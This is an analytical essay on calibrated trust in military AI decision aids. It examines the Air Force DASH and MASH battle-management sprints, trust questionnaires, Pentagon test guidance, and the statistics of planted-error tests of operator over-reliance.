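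In *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents*, Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues (2025) tested VirT-Lab, a system in which language models play the members of a team, by simulating a rescue mission that real teams had carried out. They report that the simulated outcomes aligned with the real ones, but acknowledge that language-model agents can reason inconsistently and often fail to keep to their roles.

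ASIST's public data would allow stricter tests of how closely simulated teams resemble real ones. *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* and *TRIBE* (2026) both use transcripts of Study 3 players' speech to predict team performance. Researchers could apply such a model to conversations between simulated players. If its predictions were much less accurate, the relationship between communication and performance would be different in simulated teams than in real ones.

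The most important test would be whether simulated teams respond to advice as real ones did. Researchers could recreate Study 3 with simulated players and compare teams with no adviser, a human-style adviser and each of the original AI advisers. If the simulated teams improved greatly with advisers that had no clear benefit for people, EMHAT's first measure would be overstating the value of AI. Matching the original results would be more reassuring but not conclusive, because the data have been public since 2023 and a language model may have been trained on them. A new experiment with people, run after the simulation's predictions were recorded, would avoid that problem.

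## The US Air Force's battle-management experiments of 2025 and 2026

While EMHAT simulates the people, the US Air Force has tested AI advisers with real military operators. In its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams build competing tools over about two weeks, and operators try them on simulated battle problems in Las Vegas. The Air Force reports that the best tool in DASH 3 produced sound plans about twice as often as people did, in a small fraction of the time. It has not published how often operators accepted unsound plans from the tools.

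Many of the operators are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to targets. Colonel John Ohlund leads the Air Force team that runs the sprints. The team has mapped more than 50 command and control decisions to work out which suit people and which suit machines, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. Each sprint in 2025 covered one kind of decision, and a larger experiment in 2026, called MASH, combined all three.

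### The three sprints of 2025

| Sprint | What operators had to decide | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Which actions against a target are possible, permissible and desirable | Average decision time fell seven-fold | Three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par" with people's |
| DASH 2, July | Which weapon system to use | Under 10 seconds | Accuracy on par with people's |
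| DASH 3, September | What sequence of actions to take, and with what support | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% valid for the best tool, against 48% for people |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the design of DASH 1. American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the new software. Because everyone used the software second, some of the improvement may come from practice. Practice alone is unlikely to make people seven times faster, but it could hide a small difference in accuracy. The organisers could have ruled this out by having half the crews start with the software.

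The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives the official results of DASH 2. The AI tools generated 30 times more options than people working alone, and two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid. The Air Force says one change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent, but that figure is a projection.

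Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If 70 per cent are valid, 90 of the 300 are not, and an operator would need 25 minutes to look through all 300 at five seconds each. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on Ohlund's team, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that people needed only about 16 minutes to come up with their own options. In practice an operator would look only at the first few options, so their validity matters much more than the average across all 300.

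Claude was also more cautious than the official account. He said the software took about eight seconds and produced ten options, while the human team produced three, but that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In one kind of error, the software picked a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, which can stop the sensor from detecting the target.

In DASH 3, operators had to plan both an attack and its support. A bomber might approach from several directions, for example, and each route carries different risks and needs its own refuelling, reconnaissance, cyber support and protection from air defences. Six companies and one military team built tools, and operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom used them.

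Ohlund gave the results in an Air Force account published by DVIDS, the US military's media service. The software produced plans in under a minute, "up to 90% faster than traditional methods", while people typically took about 19 minutes. These figures don't quite match, since cutting 19 minutes by 90 per cent leaves nearly two minutes. The 90 per cent may come from a different baseline, or may include some time for people to review the plans. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people's plans.

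### The best tool against typical people

The comparison sets the best tool's 97 per cent against typical human performance of 48 per cent. With seven teams competing, the winner's score probably reflects some luck. If all seven tools produced valid plans 85 per cent of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 93 per cent. The Air Force could have compared the average tool with the average crew, or retested the winning tool on new problems.

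Ohlund did not say how many plans the judges scored. The tool's true pass rate could be as low as 85 per cent if they passed 34 out of 35, but is probably between 96 and 98 per cent if they passed 970 out of 1,000. Even a thousand plans would be weaker evidence than they seem if they answered the same few problems, because they would tend to share mistakes.

He did not name the judges either, or say whether they knew which plans came from software. At MASH, operators also served as "expert evaluators" and gave feedback to developers sitting behind them. This is a good way to find faults, but people who helped shape a tool are not ideal judges of whether it outperforms their colleagues.

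Military operators' plans failed more than half the time, which is also surprising. The problems may have been unusually hard, because they combined air operations with space and cyber. The criteria may also have suited software. Ohlund lists fuel, time limits and routes among the things the tools considered, and a computer can check all of these exactly. The organisers had briefed the companies on the outputs they expected. In DASH 1 and DASH 2, software and people had made errors at about the same rate. Better tools may explain why the software outperformed people in DASH 3, but the task had also changed.

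DASH 3 may also have missed the kind of error that Claude described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. This tests whether a plan still works when an airfield closes, but not whether the software avoids choosing a weapon whose sensor cannot work through cloud. The 97 per cent figure may therefore not hold in bad weather.

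Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations. DVIDS describes these as incorrect or irrelevant outputs, which would seem to include every invalid plan. Ohlund presumably meant something narrower, such as a plan that uses a nonexistent aircraft.

The figures come from the organisations that ran the sprints, not from an independent evaluator, and Henley works in public affairs for an Air Force wing involved in them. The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork, but it was a partner in the experiments, so it was not independent either.

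The published comparison also doesn't show how good the plans were after operators had worked on them, which is the result that matters most for a human-machine team. At the end of DASH 2, the organisers compared people alone with people using the tools, measuring speed, quantity and quality, but most of the figures they released describe what the software produced by itself. The DASH 3 figures likewise compare the software's plans with people's. To show what the operator adds, the Air Force would have to publish results for people alone, the software alone and the two together. The operator may not add anything, since people with AI advice scored lower than the AI alone in all three sets of data that Henrique and Santos examined.

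### MASH and the speed of the whole team

The Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH) took place in May 2026. The Air Force's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes how three tools from different developers worked in sequence. The first recommended what to do about a target, the second matched weapons to the action, and the third added the supporting forces. Orchestrator software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

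Errors can accumulate along such a chain. Suppose the first two tools are each right 90 per cent of the time and the last 97 per cent. If their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the finished plan will be right about 79 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.97). One tool's score is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the plan an operator sees.

The Air Force gave operators the same interface whichever company's software was running behind it. This means they don't have to learn a new screen each time, and it lets the Air Force replace one company's tool with a better one. But an operator who can't tell when the tool has changed may trust the new one because of the old one's record. She also can't learn that one company's tool is weak on, say, refuelling, so she has to trust them all equally, like the students who supervised four drones without knowing which was faulty.

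One operator's remarks give a better idea of the whole team's speed than most of the official figures. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could do five or six with the tool. If he meant in the same time, each tasking took about eight to 12 minutes with the tool. That five- or six-fold improvement is close to the seven-fold improvement in DASH 1, but far from the 120-fold difference between eight seconds and 16 minutes. People evidently spent most of the time on work before or after the software produced its answer.

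That may be good news, because it would leave time for checking. But Sochia's team had also had a week's practice, and developers were improving the tools throughout. Elizabeth Frost, who led MASH for the laboratory, reported a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of plans in the second week, which either the practice or the improved tools could explain. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said data analysis was still under way, but that "initial trends" showed much faster decisions and the potential for many more viable options.

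### The three bad plans in a hundred

The over-reliance rate is the share of a tool's invalid plans that the operator accepts. If 97 per cent of the tool's plans are valid, the rate is based on three plans in every 100. Suppose three crews use this tool on 100 problems. When they reject a plan, they write their own, which is valid 48 per cent of the time, as in DASH 3.

| Crew | Invalid plans accepted | Valid plans rejected | Valid plans in the end | Time spent writing plans |
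|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 3 of 3 (100%) | 0 of 97 | 97 | None |
| Checks well | 1 of 3 (33%) | 0 of 97 | 97 + 1 = 98 | 38 minutes |
| Suspects everything | 0 of 3 (0%) | 20 of 97 | 77 + 11 = 88 | More than 7 hours |

The Air Force could describe all three crews as using a tool that produces valid plans 97 per cent of the time. The first crew's final score is almost as good as the second's only if every invalid plan does the same harm. If one of the three invalid plans would send a tanker within range of enemy missiles, it matters a great deal whether anyone catches that plan.

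Operators may also get worse at catching errors as the tools improve, because they see fewer of them. Suppose a tool produces 30 invalid plans in every 100, and the crew accepts 20 per cent of those, or 6 plans. If a better tool produces only three invalid plans in every 100 but the crew accepts 80 per cent of them, it accepts an average of 2.4. The better tool is still safer, but the number of invalid plans accepted falls by only 60 per cent, although the number produced falls by 90 per cent.

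Trust rose during DASH 3, according to the Air Force. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, said she was sceptical at first but came to trust the software because some of its outputs were "about 80% solutions", which gave her a good starting point. That is a sensible reason to use it for drafts, and someone who expects to fix a fifth of every plan will probably read each one carefully. She might read less carefully if the next version rarely needed fixing. One officer's comments aren't enough to establish whether the other operators' trust rose by the right amount, or whether anyone trusted the weaker tools less than the best one.

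Operators can also catch only the errors they can recognise. An air battle manager will probably notice that a plan has too few tankers, but may not know whether a cyberattack on a radar can start at the stated minute. Ohlund has said that these officers lack the authority to carry out space or cyber actions themselves and instead prepare options for a general. If the battle manager can't judge those parts of the plan and the general assumes that somebody has, nobody has really checked it.

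Measuring over-reliance on a tool this accurate would take about 3,200 plans. Researchers would need roughly 96 invalid plans to estimate how often operators accept them, to within about ten percentage points, and only three in 100 plans are invalid. An evaluator would therefore do better to plant errors. DASH 2 may already have produced enough natural errors, since a tool that generated 6,000 solutions with 70 per cent validity would have made 1,800. If the 711th Human Performance Wing recorded which of these operators saw and accepted, it could calculate the rate from existing data.

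### What the Air Force wants next

Ohlund wants software to take over more of the work that leads up to a decision. He uses "human in the loop" to mean that people help build the options, and "human on the loop" to mean that the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations and the person makes "some final decisions". Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the sprints, told SIGNAL Media that a human would always make the final decision.

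Both can be right, but a person on the loop chooses from options that the software has generated, and validity scores cover only those options. Ten valid options could all send the bomber in from the north, and a commander who sees ten may not think to ask about an approach from the south.

The Air Force also wants to get the tools into service faster. In July 2026 it ran another DASH, with a Space Force member leading a mixed crew. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that the sprint was meant to validate a faster way to acquire software, with operators and developers working on the same floor. She reports findings on workload but no validity figures. Frost said that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's mental capacity. Checking the machine's output less can also do this, so missed errors need to be measured alongside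 workload.

Much of the discussion of trust in 2026 has been about how to increase it. In *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, Stassis (2026) reports that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall sees simulations and exercises as key to increasing operators' trust in uncrewed aircraft. In September, Tucker (2026) wrote in *Will airmen trust AI?* that it will take new doctrine, training and permissions to make leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents, software that can carry out tasks on its own. Training could also help people judge when to trust the agents, but only if they see the agents fail.

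The worry about too little trust has some basis. The War Zone describes DARPA tests in which at least one fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Some in industry want to go well beyond persuading such pilots. At a conference in September 2026, Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes directed-energy weapons, argued that trust is crucial when airmen have only seconds to stop a drone attack. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports that he wants people to start in the loop and eventually move out of it. Hiatt has a product to sell. The shortage of time he describes also led the Army to put Patriot in automatic mode. Claude, by contrast, said in 2025 that a person would have to check the software's plans "for the foreseeable future".

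Battle managers will find it difficult to check the software's plans if good plans look strange. War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a commentary by a test pilot who has worked with the Air Force's new drones, points out that an autonomous agent's behaviour can be "both correct and unexpected". Pilots have learned to treat surprises as malfunctions. A battle manager who did the same would reject plans that no person would have thought of, which are among the main reasons to have the software, but one who learned to welcome surprises would lose a useful warning sign.

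The test pilot proposes a manual for supervising agents. It would state risk as a probability, based on how hard a task is for the agent rather than for a person, and account for how much attention the operator can spare. Applied to DASH, this would replace the single figure of 97 per cent with one for each kind of problem. A tool could reach 97 per cent overall by being right on 99 per cent of 90 routine problems and 79 per cent of ten unusual ones. An operator who knew which ten were unusual could spend her time on those.

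## Turning calibrated trust into a test requirement

A manual like the one the test pilot proposes would tell battle managers how far to trust a tool, but someone would still have to check that they trust it to that degree. The Pentagon and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023 to work out how to check this. No established standards for testing or measuring calibrated trust in AI existed when the centre began work, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. To make calibrated trust a requirement, the Pentagon needs something testers can measure and a level that counts as a pass.

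### CaTE's guidebook and the Army's survey

CaTE began as a pilot project, and its sponsors planned to bring in industry and the military's testers, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI*. In April 2025 Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice published CaTE's guidebook for developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. It was still the centre's main publication a year later, according to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026).

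The guidebook's recommendations run from development to final testing. Mellinger and colleagues want developers and testers to address the operator's trust as well as the weapon's trustworthiness, and they advise on how to discuss, design for and measure both. CaTE defines calibrated trust as a process in which people try to place an appropriate amount of trust in a machine, given its strengths and weaknesses. Lee and See treat it as a state, with trust either matching the system's capability or not. The process definition suits developers, who can keep improving the training and the displays, but a tester has to decide on a particular day whether the operators pass.

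CaTE had a laboratory at the Army's Armaments Center in New Jersey measure soldiers' trust. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events with 114 soldiers, most of them infantry. At the first, 13 soldiers played a tabletop war game featuring robots the Army might have in 2030 and 2040. Later events included a virtual battlefield, a three-week mock battle and live trials of an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot. Researchers spent a month with one group of soldiers, recording them with body cameras and microphones as they trained, planned, fought and reviewed the results.

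The laboratory also wrote its own questionnaire, because the existing ones had mostly been tested on civilians or on young service members with little field experience. Soldiers said whether they would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy" for actions that could get someone killed, such as providing covering fire or guarding a flank.

The questionnaire did not work as intended. Mezzacappa and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike. One group concerned whether the machine worked and followed the plan, another how dangerous it was, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust but counted negatively in the model. They concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", perhaps partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. The analysis used only 67 participants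 across three events, which is few for this method, so even the first three groups may not reappear in a new sample.

One of the live trials had a better design for studying calibration. Eighteen soldiers in three groups used the armed drone, which succeeded more often for some groups than for others. If trust was higher in the groups where the drone did better, the soldiers were adjusting it to the evidence. Mezzacappa and colleagues were still analysing their data when they published. But with about six soldiers per group, a comparison of two groups would reliably detect only differences of about 1.8 standard deviations or more. The trial ended when all three drones had broken, so low ratings given after that were probably well calibrated.

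It is unclear whether CaTE still operates. In September 2024, Carnegie Mellon University listed it as a centre funded by the Defense Department. Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "future funding" would support the rest of their analysis, which suggests that they did not yet have it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission* reports that the Pentagon has since renewed its contract with CaTE's host, the Software Engineering Institute, for five years, but this doesn't guarantee money for CaTE.

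### What questionnaires can measure

The Army laboratory was adding to a crowded field. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) reports that researchers have proposed more than 60 questionnaires for trust in machines, and that their quality varies widely. Razin works at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that advises the Pentagon. Alexander works at the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, in which ordinary users try a system in realistic conditions.

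Trust questionnaires are either single-factor scales, which show whether someone trusts a system, or multi-factor scales, which also help to show why. Longer questionnaires give more reliable statistics, but they are harder to repeat during a task and tire people, who then answer less carefully.

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) introduced the best-known trust questionnaire, usually called the Jian scale. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, such as that the system is deceptive, and the rest are positive, such as that it is dependable. Testers often reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 into one score. That score does not distinguish an operator who doubts a system's competence from one who suspects that someone has tampered with it, although the two need different remedies.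 An operator also cannot report that she trusts the system in clear conditions but not under jamming unless testers ask about each condition separately.

IDA researchers developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which has nine statements in two groups. One group covers how well the operator thinks she understands the system, including its limitations, and the other covers how well she thinks it performs. This split makes TOAST more useful for diagnosis. An operator who scores high on performance and low on understanding has probably learned that the system works but not when it fails, and she needs training on its limits.

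But TOAST measures only how well people think they understand a system. If the reports about Minab are right, some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, which it did not do. They might well have agreed that they understood its limitations. A short factual quiz on what the system checks would have been a better test of their knowledge.

Neither scale alone can show whether trust is calibrated, because neither uses the same units as reliability. An operator who averages 5.6 out of 7 on the Jian scale, or 80 per cent of the maximum, doesn't necessarily expect the system to be right 80 per cent of the time. A tester could instead ask her how many of the next 20 labels will be right under jamming. If she says 16 and the aid gets 10 right, she has overestimated its reliability by 30 percentage points. Her answer covers only how reliable she thinks the aid is, which is narrower than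 trust, but a tester can check that part.

### Behaviour and bodily signs

Operators' reported trust also predicts their behaviour poorly. The West Point cadets reported slightly more trust in AI than the public did but followed its wrong advice less than half as often. Razin and Alexander therefore recommend combining questionnaires with behavioural and physiological measures.

Behavioural measures include whether operators accept an output, how long they take to check it and when they take over. Researchers can also measure where a pilot looks in the cockpit and how well team members time their work together. But the reason for the behaviour can be hard to identify. Razin and Alexander cite research suggesting that people under stress may follow a robot into danger even when they don't trust it. More training in the robot's reliability might not help them, since they already doubt it and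 need another way out.

Physiological measures could reveal a change in trust before the operator acts on it. YangLu's *Classifier + EEG* describes an experiment in which people wore electrode caps while monitoring four moving dials in an Air Force task simulator. The researchers told them that either experts or novices had developed the algorithms. A difference in brain activity between the two groups would show that the label had affected people, but not whether their trust suited the machine. The equipment is also hard to use outside a laboratory, as Scielzo and Lin found when they lost much of their heart-rate data.

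### What the Pentagon's guidance covers

In 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released frameworks for testing AI. One covers human-systems integration, or how well a system suits the people who use it. The others cover the AI model, its connection to other systems and its performance in realistic missions. The CDAO described the frameworks as "aimed at building trust" (CDAO, 2024). That is an odd purpose for testing, because a test that exposes a bad system should reduce trust in it.

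*Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems*, a set of CDAO slides from February 2024, defines the human-systems test better. The test is whether the AI helps people understand their surroundings, make informed decisions and carry out their missions. A system could pass even if its users reported little trust in it. CDAO intended the guidance for working testers with no expertise in AI, and hoped to get them to "an ~80-90% solution".

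The frameworks are guidance, whereas the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures that military testers must follow in operational tests. It took effect on 9 December 2024. When they evaluate how people and the system work together, testers have to consider, among other things:

- how far the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for
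- whether there is "confidence between the user and the DoD system"
- whether the user can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm

The item on confidence is the closest to trust but the weakest of the three. It covers whether people have confidence in the system, not whether the system deserves it. The Patriot crews of 2003 would have passed it easily, but they would have had much more trouble with the third item, which requires people to notice when the machine is wrong. The manual sets no pass mark for either item, so each programme must choose its own.

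The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until the Pentagon has mature procedures for testing them. The 2024 version therefore does not cover the language model that helps Maven rank targets or a collision-avoidance system that learns by trial and reward.

The Department of Defense has separate guidance for tests during development, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, slides for the office responsible for that guidebook, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) argue that testing should be a process that starts at the beginning of a system's life, instead of a single event. This would give engineers time to fix a confusing display before the Army buys it in large numbers, after which changes are much harder.

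### A requirement with 29 planted errors

The manual's third item could become a numerical requirement. For example, the Pentagon could require 95 per cent confidence that operators accept fewer than 10 per cent of a system's errors. Testers could mix wrong outputs with correct ones and count how many of the wrong ones operators accept.

If a group of operators really accepts 10 per cent of errors, it has a 0.9 chance of catching each one. Its chance of catching all of them is 0.9 multiplied by itself once for each error:

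0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

Such a group would pass slightly more than 5 per cent of the time with 28 errors and less than 5 per cent with 29. A worse group would pass even less often. The test therefore needs 29 independent planted errors, and the operators must accept none of them. The 95 per cent describes how reliably the test fails a group that should fail, not how likely a group that has passed is to be good enough.

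The test is hard on good operators too. A group that accepts 5 per cent of errors meets the requirement comfortably but would fail more than three times out of four. Testers can make the test fairer by planting more errors and allowing a few mistakes:

| Planted errors | Most the group may accept | Chance of passing if it really accepts 10% | If it accepts 5% | If it accepts 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
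| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 88% |

Independence between trials matters a great deal. Suppose one operator in ten accepts every error and the other nine catch every error, so that the group as a whole accepts 10 per cent. If testers pick 29 operators at random and give each of them one error, the group will pass 4.7 per cent of the time, as intended. If they divide the 29 errors among only three operators, they are sampling just three people, and the group will pass whenever none of them accepts everything, which happens 73 per cent of the time (0.9³).

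The planted errors also have to be of different kinds, because operators who catch 29 plans with too few tankers may still miss a badly timed cyberattack. Testers can draw on mistakes the system has made before, but they cannot plant kinds of error that no one has thought of.

A single result can also hide poor resolution. Suppose testers plant 25 errors in clear conditions and four under jamming, and the operators catch them all. With so few errors under jamming, a group that accepts half of them would still catch all four about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). If most of the system's failures occur under jamming, testers need 29 errors in that condition alone.

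Operators could also pass by rejecting everything, so the requirement needs a second part that limits how many correct outputs they reject. This part is much easier to test, because most systems produce plenty of correct outputs.

The 10 per cent limit should depend on how often people will use the system and what its errors would do. If a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 3 per cent are wrong, operators who accept 10 per cent of the errors will let through three a day. That may be tolerable for refuelling schedules, but it is hard to defend for air strikes. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would cut this to about one every three days, but operators would have to catch all 299 planted errors in a test to show that they meet it.

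### How planted errors change vigilance

Planting errors makes the system look worse than it is, and people check an unreliable machine more carefully. With a tool that is wrong 3 per cent of the time, like the DASH 3 winner, testers would need nearly 1,000 plans to get 29 natural errors. If they planted 29 errors in a batch of 100 plans, they could finish in a day or so, but the operators would be using a tool that was wrong almost a third of the time.

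Operators might accept 5 per cent of the tool's errors in such a test but 40 per cent in service, after weeks in which it was almost always right. Their chance of passing the 29-error test would be 23 per cent at the test rate but less than one in a million at the service rate. Warning operators that there will be errors would probably also make them accept fewer in the test than in service, even if the errors were rare.

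One solution is to use more operators and show each of them fewer errors. If 29 operators each reviewed 33 plans, including one wrong plan, the error rate would stay at about 3 per cent and each of the 29 results would come from a different person. At five minutes a plan, each operator would need less than three hours. The test still wouldn't reproduce the complacency that builds up over months, so testers would do better to hide the errors in routine training after the operators have used the system for a while. They would also need 29 qualified operators, more than many specialised units could spare.

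Planted errors can also affect trust after the test. If operators see 100 plans, three with the tool's own errors and three with planted ones, they will learn that the tool is right 94 per cent of the time instead of 97. Testers should therefore tell them afterwards which errors were planted. In real operations, testers would also need a reliable way to stop any planted error that an operator accepted, since a fictitious target could lead to a real strike.

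### Why a software update reopens the question

An update can make a passed test worthless, even if the update improves the software. Suppose a tool's errors are mostly plans with too little fuel, which operators are good at spotting. Engineers fix the fuel problem, and most of the remaining errors concern the timing of cyberattacks, which operators rarely notice:

| | Errors per 1,000 plans | Share that operators accept | Errors accepted |
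|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 30 | 5% | 1.5 |
| After the update | 10 | 60% | 6 |

The tool makes a third as many errors but does four times as much damage, if every accepted error is equally harmful. A test of the software alone would show only the drop in errors. An update to the display, such as moving the fuel figures to a second screen, could have a similar effect without changing the tool's accuracy.

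The 2024 manual requires programmes to list the measures that testers will re-evaluate as sensors, data and threats change, and to set criteria for when a system needs more testing after it enters service. This is sensible, but the criteria need to cover changes in what operators accept as well as in the model's accuracy. Razin and Alexander also argue for repeated testing, because trust takes time to form. Operators who pass in their first week may be less careful by their sixth month, even if the software hasn't changed.

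Full retests would be impractical for software that changes every week. The test above takes about 80 hours of operators' time, plus the time to prepare the errors. A programme could run a small test after routine updates, using a few errors of the kinds the new version is most likely to make, and save the full test for major updates. But engineers would decide which updates count as routine, and they can misjudge how their changes affect users.

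### Whether trust should be a requirement

The Pentagon's policy makes trust a goal in its own right. Mezzacappa and colleagues quote a tenet of its 2022 strategy for responsible AI, which begins "Ensure warfighter trust". Razin and Alexander acknowledge that some people doubt whether trust can be measured, or is worth measuring. They reply that neglecting trust can have serious consequences, and their main example is the Patriot missile system.

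Before the 2003 war, the Army had tested Patriot with a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war. Even if Patriot had classified 300 simulated flights without a mistake, its true error rate could have been as high as 1 per cent, which would mean about 410 false alarms over those sorties. Razin and Alexander argue that the Patriot crews still had time to notice that the tracks weren't missiles, though the crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute.

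The Patriot case supports testing how people rely on a system more strongly than it supports making trust a requirement. If the Army had given its crews a trust questionnaire in 2002, they would probably have scored high, and commanders who wanted confident crews would have been pleased. The Army would have learned much more by simulating a friendly jet that the computer labelled as a missile and checking whether crews questioned the label.

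A minimum trust score would also penalise operators for rightly distrusting a poor system. Razin and Alexander cite findings that people may never come to trust a system whose performance falls below a threshold of 70 to 85 per cent, depending on the task. Low scores are the correct result for such a system. A programme that had to raise them could improve the system, but giving the operators an encouraging briefing would usually be cheaper.

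The alternative is to require only good reliance and good mission results. Razin and Alexander take a useful starting point from Tate's *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021). To judge whether a system is trustworthy, testers ask whether it can do what its users need when they use it correctly, and whether those users can use it correctly. Both questions concern performance, and testers can answer the second, which covers the operator, without asking how she feels.

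Mission results alone are not enough, because serious errors may be too rare to appear in a short exercise. If a tool is wrong 3 per cent of the time and operators accept a third of its errors, they will accept an average of 0.5 errors in an exercise with 50 plans. In most such exercises they will accept none and look perfect. Testers can expose the weakness by planting errors. Reliance rates should also be assessed alongside mission results, since an operator who accepts a few poor outputs may be sensibly saving her attention for something more important.

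Trust scores are still worth collecting because they can indicate that a unit is likely to switch a system off once the testers leave. A test that requires everyone to use the system can't show this. The scores can also help explain a failure. If operators accept too many of the system's errors and also trust it too much, they need to see it fail in training. If they distrust it and accept the errors anyway, they may need more time or fewer tasks.

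It is probably best to set pass marks for reliance and mission results, and to report trust without a pass mark. Razin and Alexander point out that vendors have an interest in maximising trust, even when calibrating it would mean lowering it. If a contract paid for high trust scores, the vendor would profit when operators trusted its product, whether or not they could tell when it was wrong.
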